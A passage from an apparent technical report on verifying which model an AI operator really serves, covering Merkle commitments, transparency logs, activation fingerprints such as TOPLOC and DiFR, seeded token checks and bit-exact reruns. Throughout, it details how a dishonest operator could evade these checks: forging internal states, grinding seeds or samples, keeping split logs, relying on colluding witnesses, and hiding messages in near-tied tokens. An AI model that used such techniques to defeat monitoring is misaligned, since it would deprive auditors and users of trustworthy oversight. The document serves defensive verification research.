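If the inspecting state used its own chips, the host would then be the one to suspect a hidden function. Neither side could easily resolve its suspicions by examining the chips. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* says NVIDIA discloses too little about its confidential mode for outsiders to judge whether it meets its security requirements, even though it is an ordinary commercial product. The Trustless TEE Initiative is working on open designs and on chips that outsiders can inspect without destroying them, but the Ritual engineer expects usable results to be years away.

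Rival states may not need a chip that both trust, however. The engineer observes that evidence of correct computation gets stronger as more independent parties repeat the work, because one honest party is enough to expose a discrepancy. Two states could each compute the same measurement on their own hardware and compare the results, so that neither relies on the other's processor. Both would need access to the weights and the input, which is a demanding requirement. The operator would also have to commit to its records before learning which ones the other side would recompute.

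## Fixing the records before the verifier asks for them

If an operator has to produce internal states only when a verifier asks for them, then in the subscription example it could serve B all year and log nothing. When the verifier asks about one conversation, the operator could run that conversation through A and report A's score. To prevent this, the operator must first publish a *commitment*, a short hash that fixes the data without revealing them. The verifier sends its *challenge*, a request for specific records, only after that.

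### SVIP: evidence with every reply

A verifier can stop an operator from preparing evidence later by demanding it with every reply. *SVIP* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2024) proposes such a scheme for markets where small companies and individuals rent out computing power. A user there may pay for a model with 70 billion weights and get one with 7 billion.

In SVIP, the provider runs the user's prompt through the model and uses a small network to compress the last layer's internal states into about 4 kilobytes, which it returns with the answer. The user's computer feeds the compressed states into a second small network to predict a label that the user can also compute directly from the prompt. The company that runs the market trains both networks on the advertised model's internal states alone, so the prediction usually fails on another model's states.

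If the provider can compute the label too, it can invent numbers that give the right prediction without running any model. This worked 99.9 per cent of the time when Sun and colleagues tried it. They therefore made the label depend on a secret that the user knows and the provider doesn't. With the secret, the check rejected 3.0 to 4.4 per cent of honest replies from five models, and accepted at most 2.4 per cent of replies from six smaller substitutes. A provider that sees enough prompts under one secret can learn to imitate the right numbers, so the secret has to change every 400 to 600 prompts.

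The provider returns the numbers with the answer, so it can't wait to see which users complain before producing them. But the numbers depend only on the prompt, so a provider can run the advertised model over the prompt, return the correct numbers and let another model write the answer. Running the advertised model this way adds little computation when answers are long, because a model processes a prompt in one pass but needs a further pass for every token it writes. Sun and colleagues mention using internal states from both the prompt and the answer as a possible extension.

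### A Merkle tree on four records

The simplest commitment to a log is a hash of the whole file. But the verifier would need the whole file, including every other customer's conversation, to check a single record. A *Merkle tree* solves this by hashing the records in pairs.

Take four records, $r_1$ to $r_4$, and let $\|$ mean joining two strings end to end. The operator computes

$$h_i = H(r_i), \qquad h_{12} = H(h_1 \| h_2), \qquad h_{34} = H(h_3 \| h_4), \qquad R = H(h_{12} \| h_{34}).$$

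It publishes only $R$, the *root*, which is 32 bytes long. Later the verifier asks for record 3, and the operator sends $r_3$ together with $h_4$ and $h_{12}$. The verifier then:

1. hashes $r_3$ to get $h_3$;
2. joins $h_3$ to $h_4$ and hashes the result to get $h_{34}$;
3. joins $h_{12}$ to $h_{34}$, hashes again and compares the result with $R$.

If the two roots match, $r_3$ was in third place when the operator computed the root. Suppose $r_3$ contains a probe score of 0.91 and the operator later wants to change it to 0.08. The operator would have to find a different record that leads to the same root, which means finding two different inputs with the same hash at some step between the record and the root. The verifier sees only two hashes computed from the other three records.

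Doubling the number of records in the log adds one hash to each opening. Opening one record in a log of $2^{20}$ records, a little over a million, takes 20 hashes, or 640 bytes, plus the record itself.

The two hashes can reveal what is in a record if its contents are easy to guess. A verifier who holds $h_4$ and knows everything in record 4 except a two-digit score can hash the record with each of the hundred possible scores until the result matches $h_4$. A random number in each record prevents this.

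Other trees can have shorter openings. *TensorCommitments* (Baser, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2026) replaces the hashes with algebraic commitments suited to blocks of internal states, and reports much faster verification than with a Merkle tree. But it compares trees with 64 branches at every node, where a Merkle opening includes 63 neighbouring hashes per level, or 252 in total for 16.8 million records. A Merkle tree with two branches per node needs 24 for the same number of records. An ordinary Merkle tree is good enough for a verifier who opens a few hundred records.

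### What goes into the tree

The root is the same length whether the records contain probe scores or every number the network computed, but the operator has to store all the data it committed to. At about 262 kilobytes per token, the raw internal states for a million thousand-token answers would take up about 262 terabytes.

The operator normally has to keep the numbers until a challenge comes, because recomputing them would introduce numerical noise that changes the hash, and the opening would fail.

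*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* commits to even more data than this. For one run of a model with 7 billion weights, its Merkle tree covers 192 blocks of 64 rows each, which makes 12,288 rows to hash. Each row has 4,096 numbers, so at two bytes per number the total is about 100 megabytes.

Measurements take far less space than raw states. The 32 strongest features that Liu keeps per token take 192 bytes if each feature needs four bytes for its index and two for its value, roughly 1,400 times less than the raw states. A probe score takes a few bytes. But a verifier who later thinks of a better probe can't apply it to old scores. An operator could commit to both the raw states and the measurements, then keep the raw states for a few weeks and the measurements for years. The verifier could then apply new probes to the raw states during those weeks.

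Each record also has to state what its numbers belong to. Anything it leaves open, the operator can decide after seeing the challenge.

| The record must fix | Otherwise the operator could |
|---|---|
| the model, by a hash of its weights | name whichever model fits the numbers |
| the full input, including any system prompt | use one harmless record for many conversations |
| the output | attach the numbers to a different answer |
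| the token's position | answer a question about one token with another token's values |
| the measuring function and layer | pick a probe that happens to give a low score |
| a fresh random number | reuse an old record when a conversation repeats |

Liu's entries have a place for all six, though they identify the model by name rather than by a hash of its weights. The random number is most useful if the user or verifier supplies it, because an operator that picks the number itself can prepare the record in advance.

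### When to commit, and who picks the sample

An operator that commits once a day has up to a day to run A over B's conversations. If it has to commit with each reply, it must run A while the user waits. *IMMACULATE* has the server return a commitment with every answer, in this case to the scores from which the model picked its tokens. The auditor sends queries that look like any other user's and demands a proof only after receiving the answer and the commitment, so an operator that can't recognise auditors has to treat every user as a possible one.

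The operator must also have no control over which records are checked. In *VeriLLM* (2025), a scheme for models that run across many independent computers, each computer posts a Merkle root for its share of the internal states. A hash of all the roots then determines which positions to check, so nobody can predict them before the last root is posted.

This works less well with a single operator, which knows all the roots before it publishes any. It can compute the sample in private and, if the sample includes a false record, change a random number and try again. Suppose 1 per cent of the records are false and the rule picks 300. About one sample in twenty will miss all the false ones, so the operator needs about twenty attempts, each taking a fraction of a second. When there is only one operator, the verifier should therefore draw its own random numbers after it receives the root.

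### Logs that the operator can't rewrite

A service that runs for months produces many roots, and an operator could quietly drop one or replace it. *Hash chains* make this visible. *Post-Quantum-Resilient Audit Evidence for Long-Lived Regulated Systems* (2025) gives the usual formula, in which every entry $E_i$ goes into a hash together with the hash before it:

$$\ell_i = H(\ell_{i-1} \| E_i).$$

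The latest value, $\ell_T$, depends on every earlier entry. If the operator changes, removes or reorders an entry from January, recomputing the value for March gives a different result.

The same construction can track a model that keeps learning during deployment. Nagaraj (2026), in *Telemetry and Concealment in Self-Adapting Generative AI*, hashes each version of the weights together with the previous hash and a hash of the new training data. This would give a verifier a dated series of reference weights. Nagaraj writes that checking the latest hash is enough to certify the whole history, but this is true only if the verifier received each hash when it was computed. An operator that hands over its first hash in June can rewrite the history before then and compute a new chain to match.

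Much of the older work on secure logs assumed that the adversary was someone other than the machine's operator. *NovaFabric* (2026), a logging system for AI agents, traces the field back to Haber and Stornetta, who linked hashes for time-stamping, and to Schneier and Kelsey, who protected log entries on a machine that an attacker might later take over. Entries written before the break-in stay safe, but a dishonest operator controls the machine from the first day, so there may be no safe entries. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) makes a similar point about CloudTrail, Amazon's log service, whose integrity checks rely on trusting Amazon. Trusting the operator doesn't work when the operator is a party to the dispute.

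Someone other than the operator therefore has to hold the hashes. The best-known example is Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for the certificates that browsers use to recognise websites. In the Internet Engineering Task Force's standard, *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (2021), each log is a growing Merkle tree, and its operator can efficiently prove that the current tree contains everything in any earlier one. Anyone with a signed receipt can later demand proof that the entry is in the log, and failure to provide it is evidence against the operator. An AI user with a receipt for a conversation could likewise demand proof that its record is in the log.

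Even if logs can only grow, the operator can keep two of them. It can show a regulator one that omits an embarrassing conversation, and show the customer who had that conversation one that includes it. Each log is consistent and every opening verifies, so the regulator and the customer would find out only by comparing roots, which they have no particular reason to do.

Independent parties called *witnesses* make the comparison for them. A witness remembers the last root it saw and signs a new one only after checking that the new tree contains the old one. The specification *tlog cosignature* defines these signatures, and a reader of the log can require several before trusting an entry. A witness handles only hashes, so the operator doesn't have to show it any conversations.

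In 2022, developers on the mailing list of Sigsum, a project that builds such logs, disagreed about whether a witness that signs once is claiming anything about the log or only about what it has seen. One argued that a witness that signs twice is claiming that every entry in the smaller tree is still in the larger one. A verifier should therefore keep the old signatures as well as the latest.

Witnesses can also be dishonest. *AIREP* (2026), a protocol for recording the decisions of AI systems, warns that a colluding witness can sign two conflicting logs, and that exposing this requires comparing what several independent witnesses or observers have seen. It adds that a witness doesn't establish that every relevant event reached the log. If the operator never logged B's conversations, even honest witnesses would sign a log that omits them.

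Ordinary witnesses don't check whether the entries are true. *Self-Verifying Measurement Records* (2026) describes a stronger kind of witness for hardware benchmarks, where a second device repeats the computation and must get exactly the same bits. Numerical noise makes this hard to do for large language models, at least across different machines.

AI operators could use an existing design for this. The IETF's *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains* describes a general service that registers signed statements in a ledger and issues receipts. The document covers only software supply chains, but the service accepts any kind of content, so an operator could register a Merkle root.

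### Liu's committed feature traces

Liu's April 2026 preprint applies the commit-first order to interpretable measurements of internal states. The provider lists the 32 strongest features at each token, builds a Merkle tree over the lists and sends the root with the answer. The verifier then picks random positions, checks their openings against the root and scores the features.

For the scoring, Liu prepared a public library of 96 short test prompts, on subjects such as grammar, arithmetic and facts. For each prompt $i$ the library lists a set $S_i$ of 32 features, with the average value $\mu_{ij}$ of each feature in honest runs and its typical variation $\sigma_{ij}$. With all 96 prompts in use, the score of an opened position is

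$$z = \frac{1}{96}\sum_{i=1}^{96}\;\frac{1}{32}\sum_{j \in S_i}\frac{|f_j-\mu_{ij}|}{\sigma_{ij}},$$

where $f_j$ is the committed value of feature $j$, or zero if that feature is not among the 32. A score near 1 means that the values differ from the library by about as much as honest runs do. The verifier rejects anything above a threshold, which is 1.509 for Qwen3-1.7B and 1.09 for Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. The three models have between 1.7 and 9 billion weights.

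The test rejected all 17 cheating providers in the headline result and all 33 in Liu's full table. Some ran another model and converted its internal states to the right format. These scored at least 34 times the threshold on Qwen3-1.7B. Others knew the full library and trained a small substitute to imitate the advertised model's internal states. The one that came closest to passing scored 4.19, or 2.78 times the threshold, and became noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text. On Gemma-2-9B, the imitator scored 40 times the threshold and its text prediction collapsed.

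The margin of 2.78 is not large, given that the attack took only 24 minutes of training on one GPU, for about 32 cents. Doubling the number of trainable parameters and training for longer didn't help the attack, and neither did direct access to the scoring rule. However, Liu did not test full retraining, which a real operator could afford.

Most of the substitutes are also unlike B in the subscription example, which is a further-trained copy of the advertised model. The closest is Gemma-2-2B-it, which is Gemma-2-2B further trained to follow instructions. Liu reports that it came closest to the threshold among the untrained substitutes, at 2.3 times the threshold on an older scoring scale. A copy with lighter training might well score lower, and nobody seems to have tried one.

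Committing to the records added 18.5 per cent to the time of a forward pass for a single request, but only 2.1 per cent when the GPU processed 32 requests together.

### The comparison with SVIP

Liu also compared the protocol with what the paper calls an SVIP-style baseline. The new protocol caught all 11 cheating providers, while the baseline caught none.

The comparison applies different rules to the baseline and the new protocol. In the baseline, the provider serves a substitute model, waits for the verifier's question and runs the advertised model to answer it. Under the new protocol, the provider has to commit the substitute's own features. If it could also run the advertised model and commit that model's features, it would pass all 11 times. The experiment therefore shows the harm in letting a provider answer after the fact, which is a good argument for committing first, but it doesn't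 show that a commitment stops a provider willing to run both models.

Liu's baseline also isn't quite SVIP. Liu describes the provider returning SVIP's numbers on demand after serving, but in Sun and colleagues' design the provider sends them with every reply. The published scheme does have a gap, because its numbers don't depend on the answer, but Liu tested a different one.

### Honest and forged traces on different scales

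Liu reports no false alarms in 112 honest runs, but the threshold of 1.509 is the highest score among those same runs, so none of them could have exceeded it.

An earlier threshold gives a better idea of how many false alarms to expect from new honest runs. Liu first set it at 1.13, based on 64 honest runs that all scored 1.12 or lower. After 48 more honest runs, 24 of the 112 scores were above 1.13. All 24 came from the new runs, so half of those would have set off false alarms. Liu then raised the threshold, but nobody has tested the new one on another batch of honest runs on Qwen3-1.7B.

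There is a more serious problem with the scores for forged records. Liu considers a provider that never runs the advertised model and makes up 32 features to suit the library. An appendix calculates the lowest score such a provider could get on Qwen3-1.7B, which is 44.24, or 29 times the threshold. Here is that number beside the others for the same model:

| What the verifier scores | Score on Qwen3-1.7B |
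|---|---|
| 112 honest runs | 0.24 to 1.51 |
| best trained imitator | 4.19 |
| four other models, with converted internal states | 52.4 to 81.3 |
| best possible made-up features | 44.24 |

The calculation of the 44.24 minimum does not depend on the features being made up. The library contains 1,472 features and a record can hold only 32, so most terms in the formula count a feature as missing, whichever features the record lists. The minimum therefore applies to any list of 32 features that the verifier scores against all 96 prompts, including an honest one, yet the honest runs scored below 1.6.

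Liu must have scored the honest runs in some other way. Most likely, each honest run processed the library's own prompts, and Liu compared the features from each prompt only with the reference values for that prompt. The best imitator's score of 4.19 is also far below the supposed minimum, so Liu probably scored it the same way. If so, the comparison between honest runs and imitators is fair, though it covers only 96 known prompts. The figure of 29 times the threshold is not a fair comparison, because the score comes from one procedure and the threshold from another. We don't know how made-up features would score under the procedure for honest runs.

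It is also unclear how the test would work on real conversations. A user's question about subscriptions won't activate the features of 96 unrelated prompts. If the verifier applied the published formula and the full library to an honest record of that conversation, the score would be at least 44.24 and the verifier would reject the record. Liu calls the honest runs synthetic, and the paper gives no false-alarm rate for ordinary use. Committing to features before a challenge doesn't depend on this scoring rule, but the evidence that the rule can distinguish an honest service from a dishonest one is weaker than the paper's main results suggest.

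### An operator that commits the wrong model's states

A better scoring rule would still not help against the subscription fraud, because the operator can commit A's features alongside B's answer before anyone asks, and every opening is then correct. Liu's defence is the extra cost of running A, which deters only an operator that cheats to save money. Baser and colleagues acknowledge the same limit in their own scheme, writing that commitment checks "do not establish provenance".

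Commitments do make this fraud harder, because the operator can no longer wait for a complaint and then prepare one false record. It has to prepare one on time for every conversation the verifier might open, and it can't withdraw the records afterwards. If an employee reveals the fraud two years later, or the verifier obtains B's weights, the log still contains B's words next to A's internal states, with a date and the witnesses' signatures.

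## Rerunning the model to test a record

A verifier who has the reference weights can recompute the internal states instead of trusting the operator. This is the most direct way to test claim 2, that the declared model produces these internal states on this text. If the user also controls the randomness in the model's word choices, a rerun can give evidence for claim 3, that the model wrote the answer.

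### The procedure

Suppose the operator has committed to its records and the verifier has picked one. The verifier then:

1. obtains the weights of the declared model, hashes them and compares the hash with the one the operator published;
2. checks the record against the commitment and takes from it the full input, the output and the settings;
3. joins the input and the output into one text and runs the model over it in a single forward pass;
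4. copies the internal states at the layer named in the record and applies the same measuring function;
5. compares the result with the record.

The third step takes less GPU time than generating the answer did, because the verifier already has every token and the GPU doesn't have to read all the weights from memory again for each one. According to *DiFR*, the GPU processes three to five times as many tokens per second this way as it does when generating them.

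Other papers claim that checking takes much less work. *INTELLECT-2* (2025), a report on training a model on strangers' computers, says the check is up to 100 times faster than the original work. *VeriLLM* says its check takes about 1 per cent of the original computation, but it gets this figure by dividing the length of the prompt by the length of the whole text. That gives 1 per cent only if the prompt is a hundredth of the text, and it leaves out the work of processing the answer. *DiFR*'s range is safer to plan with.

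The last step is a weaker test if the record contains only a probe score, because many different internal states have the same score. Models A and B from the subscription example would probably both score near zero on most harmless conversations. A match on a hundred numbers is much less likely to happen by accident. An operator that logs probe scores should therefore also commit to a *fingerprint*, a compressed form of the internal states that is small enough to store for every conversation.

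### Why honest runs differ

Honest runs differ slightly because the order of additions affects the rounding. Many models store their internal states in a two-byte number format called bf16. Between 256 and 512 this format has only even numbers, so 257 becomes 256. Adding the three numbers 256, 1 and −256 in two different orders then gives

$$(256 + 1) - 256 = 256 - 256 = 0, \qquad (256 - 256) + 1 = 1.$$

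GPUs keep extra digits during a long sum and round at the end, so real errors are usually much smaller than this. But a single number inside a large model is a sum of thousands of products. The GPU splits the sum into chunks, adds up the chunks in parallel and combines the results. How it splits them depends on the type of GPU, the software version, the number of GPUs sharing the work and the number of requests the machine processes together, which changes from moment to moment on a busy server.

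A tiny difference can also change which of two almost equally likely tokens the model picks, and the two texts diverge from then on. *DiFR* cites an experiment in which a model with 235 billion weights answered one prompt 1,000 times, always taking the most likely token, and produced 80 different answers. The verifier avoids this by feeding the recorded output into the model instead of having it generate the answer again.

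A small difference between the recorded and recomputed numbers remains, so the verifier needs a threshold for how much to accept. The usual method is to run the declared model honestly many times, on every kind of hardware and software the verifier allows, and measure how far these runs differ from the verifier's own. The verifier then sets the threshold just above nearly all of these differences. Raising the threshold means fewer honest operators fail, but it gives a dishonest one more room to hide something.

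Choosing which runs count as honest takes some judgement. *DiFR* tested the model Qwen3-30B-A3B with two serving programs, vLLM and HuggingFace Transformers. Both ran the right weights at full precision, yet the HuggingFace runs differed from the reference about as much as runs that deliberately stored part of the model's working memory at lower precision. *DiFR* left the HuggingFace runs out of the honest set because including them would have made the lower-precision runs look normal. With those runs excluded, an operator using HuggingFace would have looked suspicious. The paper leaves it to the user of the test to decide whether such differences are acceptable.

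### TOPLOC

In early 2025, Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues published *TOPLOC*, which proposes a fingerprint that tolerates numerical noise. The same noise would change an ordinary hash. They had noticed that rounding affects small numbers most. When two large numbers nearly cancel, as in the example above, one run may produce zero and another a small remainder, while the largest numbers come out almost the same each time.

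TOPLOC therefore keeps only the 128 largest values in the last layer, once every 32 tokens. Storing each value's position would take twice as much space as storing the value, so the method instead finds a polynomial that passes through all 128 points, each made up of a position and its value, and stores the polynomial's 128 coefficients. The verifier can put a position into the polynomial and get the value back. The coefficients and a little bookkeeping data take 258 bytes per 32 tokens, compared with 262 kilobytes for the full last layer of an 8-billion-weight model.

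After the rerun, the verifier finds the 128 largest values in its own result and looks up the recorded values at the same positions. A bf16 number has an exponent, which gives its rough size, and a mantissa, which gives its digits. The verifier counts how many of the 128 exponents differ and, where they match, measures how far apart the mantissas are. The record fails if more than 38 exponents differ, or if the mantissa differences have a mean above 10 units or a median above 8.

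These limits come from honest runs on different GPUs and with different versions of the attention code (the part of the model that relates tokens to each other). In the worst honest case, 28 exponents disagreed. When one model produced the text and states and another checked them, at least 125 disagreed. Hidden system prompts also caused more disagreements than any honest run. A short instruction to praise tacos in every response changed at least 67 exponents, and a longer one to advertise a vitamin supplement changed at least 95.

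So the test detects a different model or a hidden prompt of this kind by a comfortable margin. But Ong and colleagues say that small prompt changes and slight further training are much harder to detect, and B in the subscription example may be a slightly retrained copy of A. They also found only a small margin between the usual two-byte format and a one-byte format that some operators use to save money.

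### Projecting onto random directions

Activation-DiFR, one of two methods in *DiFR*, gets more out of fewer bytes. Let $a$ be the list of $D$ numbers that the operator's model computes at one token, with $D$ typically 4,096 or more, and let $\hat a$ be the verifier's version. Both sides use the same random seed to generate a matrix $P$ with $k$ rows, where $k$ might be 8. Each row is a random direction. The operator stores the fingerprint $f = Pa$, and the verifier computes

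$$d = \lVert f - P\hat a \rVert,$$

the distance between the two fingerprints. A mathematical result from 1984, the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, guarantees that random projections roughly preserve distances. If $a$ and $\hat a$ are far apart, their fingerprints will usually be far apart too, even though each has only a few numbers.

The researchers tested this on three models with 2,000 prompts. One of the frauds they simulated was *4-bit quantization*, in which the operator rounds every weight to one of 16 levels so that the model needs less memory. They report results as an AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen fraudulent sample scores worse than a randomly chosen honest one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. For 4-bit quantization, Activation-DiFR reached an AUC above 0.999 with only two tokens.

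That figure averages over all thresholds, including some with far too many false alarms. If only thresholds with at most 1 per cent false alarms are counted, the figure for Qwen3-30B-A3B, the noisiest of the three models, is 0.985 with two tokens and 1.000 with four. A typical answer has hundreds of tokens, so the difference hardly matters in practice.

Activation-DiFR also needs less data than TOPLOC for the same accuracy. In the hardest comparison, where the operator and verifier used different types of GPU, Activation-DiFR detected a lower-precision working memory almost perfectly with 7.25 bytes per token, while TOPLOC needed 32.

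### Fingerprints and the choice of words

Neither fingerprint depends on how the model selected its output tokens, so both establish only what *DiFR* calls "reconstructability", not that the model generated the text. Ong and colleagues describe the same gap in their own method, TOPLOC, which will accept a record even if a cheap model generated the answer and the expensive one only processed it to supply the internal states.

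*DiFR*'s measurements on Qwen3-30B-A3B show this gap. The table gives the AUC with at most 1 per cent false alarms, where 0.5 still means guessing. Token-DiFR, the paper's other method, compares words instead of internal states.

| What the operator did wrong | Activation-DiFR, 16 tokens | Token-DiFR, 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| rounded the weights to 4 bits | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| kept working memory at lower precision | 0.998 | 1.000 |
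| used the wrong random seed | 0.506 | 1.000 |
| made the choice of words slightly more random | 0.507 | 0.498 |

A wrong seed changes which words the model picks but not how it processes them afterwards, so the fingerprint detects it no better than guessing would. Both methods fail to detect the change in the bottom row, though Token-DiFR detects it within a few thousand tokens when the verifier uses the same hardware and software as the operator.

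The training run in *INTELLECT-2* uses text generated on strangers' computers. The owners are paid for this, so they have a reason to do less work than required. The project uses TOPLOC to check the computation and adds separate checks on the sampling and the data.

### The seeded token check

In the subscription example, a verifier who reruns A over B's sales pitch can check how likely A would have been to write it. The simplest version of this test averages how unlikely each word is under A. *DiFR* defeated it by making a degraded model choose its words a little less randomly until its average matched the real model's. Detection then fell almost to the level of guessing.

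Token-DiFR asks a narrower question: which word would A have chosen here, given the same random numbers? The model gives each possible token $i$ a score $\ell_i$, called a logit. Common serving software then adds a random number $g_i$ to each score and takes the token with the highest total. A setting called the temperature, $T$, controls how much the random numbers count:

$$z_i = \ell_i + T g_i.$$

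The $g_i$ come from a seed. A verifier who knows the seed can generate exactly the same random numbers, so only numerical noise in the logits can make an honest operator's choice differ from the verifier's. For a claimed token $t^*$, the Token-DiFR score is

$$\delta = \max_i z_i - z_{t^*},$$

with an upper limit so that a few extreme values don't dominate the average. If the verifier would have picked the same token, $\delta$ is zero.

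Take a point in the sales pitch where the next word is the name of a plan. The verifier runs A over everything up to that point and adds the random numbers from the seed, with $T = 1$:

| Token | A's logit | Random number | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| "basic" | 5.0 | 0.3 | 5.3 |
| "premium" | 3.2 | 0.9 | 4.1 |
| "either" | 2.0 | −0.4 | 1.6 |

A would have written "basic". The user received "premium", so $\delta = 5.3 - 4.1 = 1.2$.

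These logits give "premium" a probability of about 14 per cent, so a verifier who didn't have the seed would have little reason to suspect the word. It is hard to explain once the seed is known, because fewer than one token in a thousand had a score this high in *DiFR*'s honest runs of Llama 3.1 8B. If such outliers occur independently, fewer than 1 in 250 honest answers of 300 tokens would contain three of them.

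Most tokens provide no evidence, because any reasonable model would produce them. In *DiFR*'s tests, 76 to 85 per cent of tokens matched what the verifier expected even with the wrong seed. A 4-bit copy of the model with the right seed matched on 92 or 93 per cent. The verifier therefore has to combine evidence from many tokens. About 300 are enough to detect 4-bit quantization with an AUC above 0.999. When false alarms are limited to at most 1 per cent, the AUC on Qwen3-30B-A3B is 0.977 with about 300 tokens and reaches 1.000 with 1,000.

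A copy like B may be harder to detect than any of these, because B might write exactly what A would until somebody asks about subscriptions. *DiFR* did not test a retrained copy, but it did simulate a fault that, 1 per cent of the time, picks a token at random from the few most likely. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, it could not detect the mildest version of this fault from the average score, but it detected it perfectly with 10,000 tokens when it used only the most extreme scores. A verifier who suspects rare misconduct should therefore check the most extreme scores as well as the average.

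The user or the verifier has to choose the seed. An operator who chooses it can let B write the pitch first and then search for a seed under which A would have written the same words. For one word with a probability of 14 per cent, this takes about seven attempts. Five such words would take roughly 20,000 attempts, which still requires little compute because the operator computes A's logits only once and then draws new random numbers. The search soon becomes impractical for longer answers, but a short answer from B could pass the test.

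The verifier must also know exactly how the operator turns logits into tokens. *DiFR* recommends that providers agree on a common sampling program and let clients set the seed for each request. Speculative decoding is a widely used way to speed up generation, in which a small model proposes tokens and the large one accepts or rejects them. *DiFR* sketches a way to check one version of it but does not test speculative decoding.

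If these conditions are met and the user has their own copy of the answer, the seeded check gives real evidence for claim 3. To pass the check while serving B, the operator would need B to choose nearly the same words as A, which would defeat the purpose of the sales pitch. When two tokens are almost tied, the operator can still choose either one and blame rounding. That leaves too little freedom to change a recommendation but may be enough to hide a message, a risk that *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* addresses.

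### Exact reruns

The remaining freedom would disappear if the verifier could reproduce the operator's rounding errors exactly. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, a June 2026 preprint from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that this is usually possible. Most of what looks like random noise is the predictable result of a particular order of additions, and a verifier who knows the order can repeat it. The operator has to log five things:

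- the type of GPU;
- the exact weights, in the format in which it serves them;
- how it divides the model among GPUs, separately for reading prompts and for writing answers;
- the versions of all relevant software, including any custom code;
- the number of requests that the machine processed together in each forward pass.

The first four items on the list rarely change. The batch size changes constantly, but it is one whole number per pass, so recording it adds almost nothing to the log. The list omits the seed and the temperature because it covers only the arithmetic. A verifier who also wants to check the choice of words needs both.

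Cankaya ran models from the Mistral, Qwen, Kimi, DeepSeek and GLM families, usually on prompts of about 10,000 tokens, and repeated each run under fixed conditions. The results were identical to the last bit, even on two GPUs of the same type rented from different companies, except for some models with weights compressed to integers, including Kimi-K2-Thinking. Part of the software for these models adds numbers in whatever order the processor finishes computing them, so no log could make the results repeatable. Qwen3-8B had the same problem in one compressed format, but using a different piece of software fixed it.

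The other requests in a batch affected the rounding only through their number. Their content made no difference in any of the experiments, so a verifier could check one customer's conversation without seeing the others. (This may not hold for every model. *DiFR* points out that in some designs, other requests can influence which parts of the network process a token.)

Different types of GPU can add numbers in different orders. An A100 and an H100 gave different results, though the H100 and H200 matched. For verifiers who don't have the operator's hardware, Cankaya wrote a program that simulates the GPU's rounding on ordinary CPUs. On Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-weight model, it exactly reproduced the feed-forward part of a layer for the A100, L40, L40S and H100. For the attention part, Cankaya reports no differences in about 71 million intermediate numbers on a 4,000-token text.

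This result is impressive, but it is narrower than the list of four GPUs suggests. On the L40, the imitation matched exactly with one of NVIDIA's software libraries, but with the library that standard PyTorch uses, 17 per cent of the layer's outputs differed at 8,000 tokens. On the H100, short texts sometimes triggered NVIDIA code whose workings are secret, and the imitation failed there too. Cankaya reports a pass through all 36 layers only for the A100, on texts of 32 and 250 tokens. The program doesn't yet handle mixture-of-experts models, though Cankaya expects adding support for them to be straightforward. These models use only part of their weights for each token, and they include most of today's leading models.

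If exact reruns become routine, the comparison will no longer need a tolerance, so a record containing the states of even a slightly retrained copy will fail. An operator that has committed to a hash of the model's internal states will also no longer have to store them until the challenge, because it can recompute them and get the same hash.

Reading a text in one pass rounds differently from writing it token by token, so a verifier who wants to match states from the writing phase has to repeat it token by token and loses the speed of the single pass. Cankaya estimates the computing power needed to check a model that uses 100 billion weights per token. Checking 3,200 conversations a day, each about 6,000 tokens long, would take the raw arithmetic capacity of three server CPUs, and checking 32,000 conversations of 100,000 tokens would take about 275. Imitating the GPU's rounding multiplies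 both CPU counts by at least ten.

The higher estimate looks too low because it seems to assume that a CPU achieves 100 per cent of its peak speed, while the lower one assumes 60 per cent. At 60 per cent, the higher estimate would be about 460 CPUs, or 4,600 with the rounding. A government or a large audit firm could afford that, and most verifiers would need far fewer. Owning one GPU of each type that the operator uses would be cheaper still.

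### Who may hold the weights

All of these methods require the weights. According to *DiFR*, developers can use them to check their own services, and anyone can use them to check a model with public weights, but outsiders can't use them when the weights are secret. The models that safety auditors care about most usually have secret weights.

If the operator reruns the model itself and reports a match, the verifier learns nothing. Giving the auditor a copy of the weights solves this but creates a second place from which someone could steal them. A developer will probably resist, for instance by invoking the security restrictions that the Illinois law allows.

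As a compromise, the verifier can rerun the model where the weights are kept, using a few machines in a guarded room or a trusted execution environment on a processor it has approved. Reruns need only a handful of machines, so seals and site visits are practical. The verifier still has to trust those machines, but not every server that handles customer requests.

The verifier also has to know that the operator deploys these weights, since the hash would still match if the servers ran B, as they do in the subscription example. The evidence has to come from answers the operator gave to real users. The verifier can collect saved answers from users, or send its own questions from an account that looks like any other, and then apply the seeded token check with the weights it received. If the answers consistently match, the operator served these users either those weights or a model with almost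 identical outputs.

*DiFR* tried a version of this on five companies that host Llama 3.1 8B, using 2,000 prompts each at temperature zero, where the model always picks the most likely token and no seed is needed. Groq's answers were close to those of the full-precision model. SiliconFlow's were close to those of a one-byte version, which it advertised using. Answers from Hyperbolic, Cerebras and DeepInfra diverged more. Cerebras and DeepInfra were using an older conversation template with an older system prompt, which probably explains much of the difference.

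The check can detect a changed system prompt as well as changed weights, but the score alone doesn't show which of them changed. Because few ordinary customers use temperature zero, a dishonest operator could also pass tests at that setting by sending those requests to the right model and all others to a different one.

An honest operator can fail the test by giving the auditor a different version of the model from the one it serves. Many developers train at one precision and serve at a lower one to save memory. If the auditor receives the training version, every rerun will show the same pattern as when an operator fraudulently substitutes a 4-bit model. The published hash should therefore be computed from the weights as the servers load them.

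### What a signature adds to a record the verifier can recompute

A verifier who has recomputed the internal states doesn't need a signature to believe claim 2. The signature is useful when the recorded states are wrong, because it shows who is responsible.

When a rerun exposes a false record, the verifier can take it to a regulator. If the record is unsigned, the operator can claim that the verifier made it up. But if the operator signed it, a regulator with access to the weights can repeat the computation and confirm that the declared model doesn't produce the numbers the operator signed.

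*VeriLLM* bases penalties on this kind of test. Each computer in its network signs the Merkle root of its share of the internal states, and so does the scheduler, which passes the states to the next computer. If the states later turn out to be wrong, the two signatures show whether the computer produced bad numbers or the scheduler changed them on the way. Everyone in the network pays a deposit that they can lose. A single operator could sign a contract with similar terms.

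### Different computations with the same output

A rerun shows what the declared model computes from a text, but the operator's machine could have computed something different at the time and still produced the same answer.

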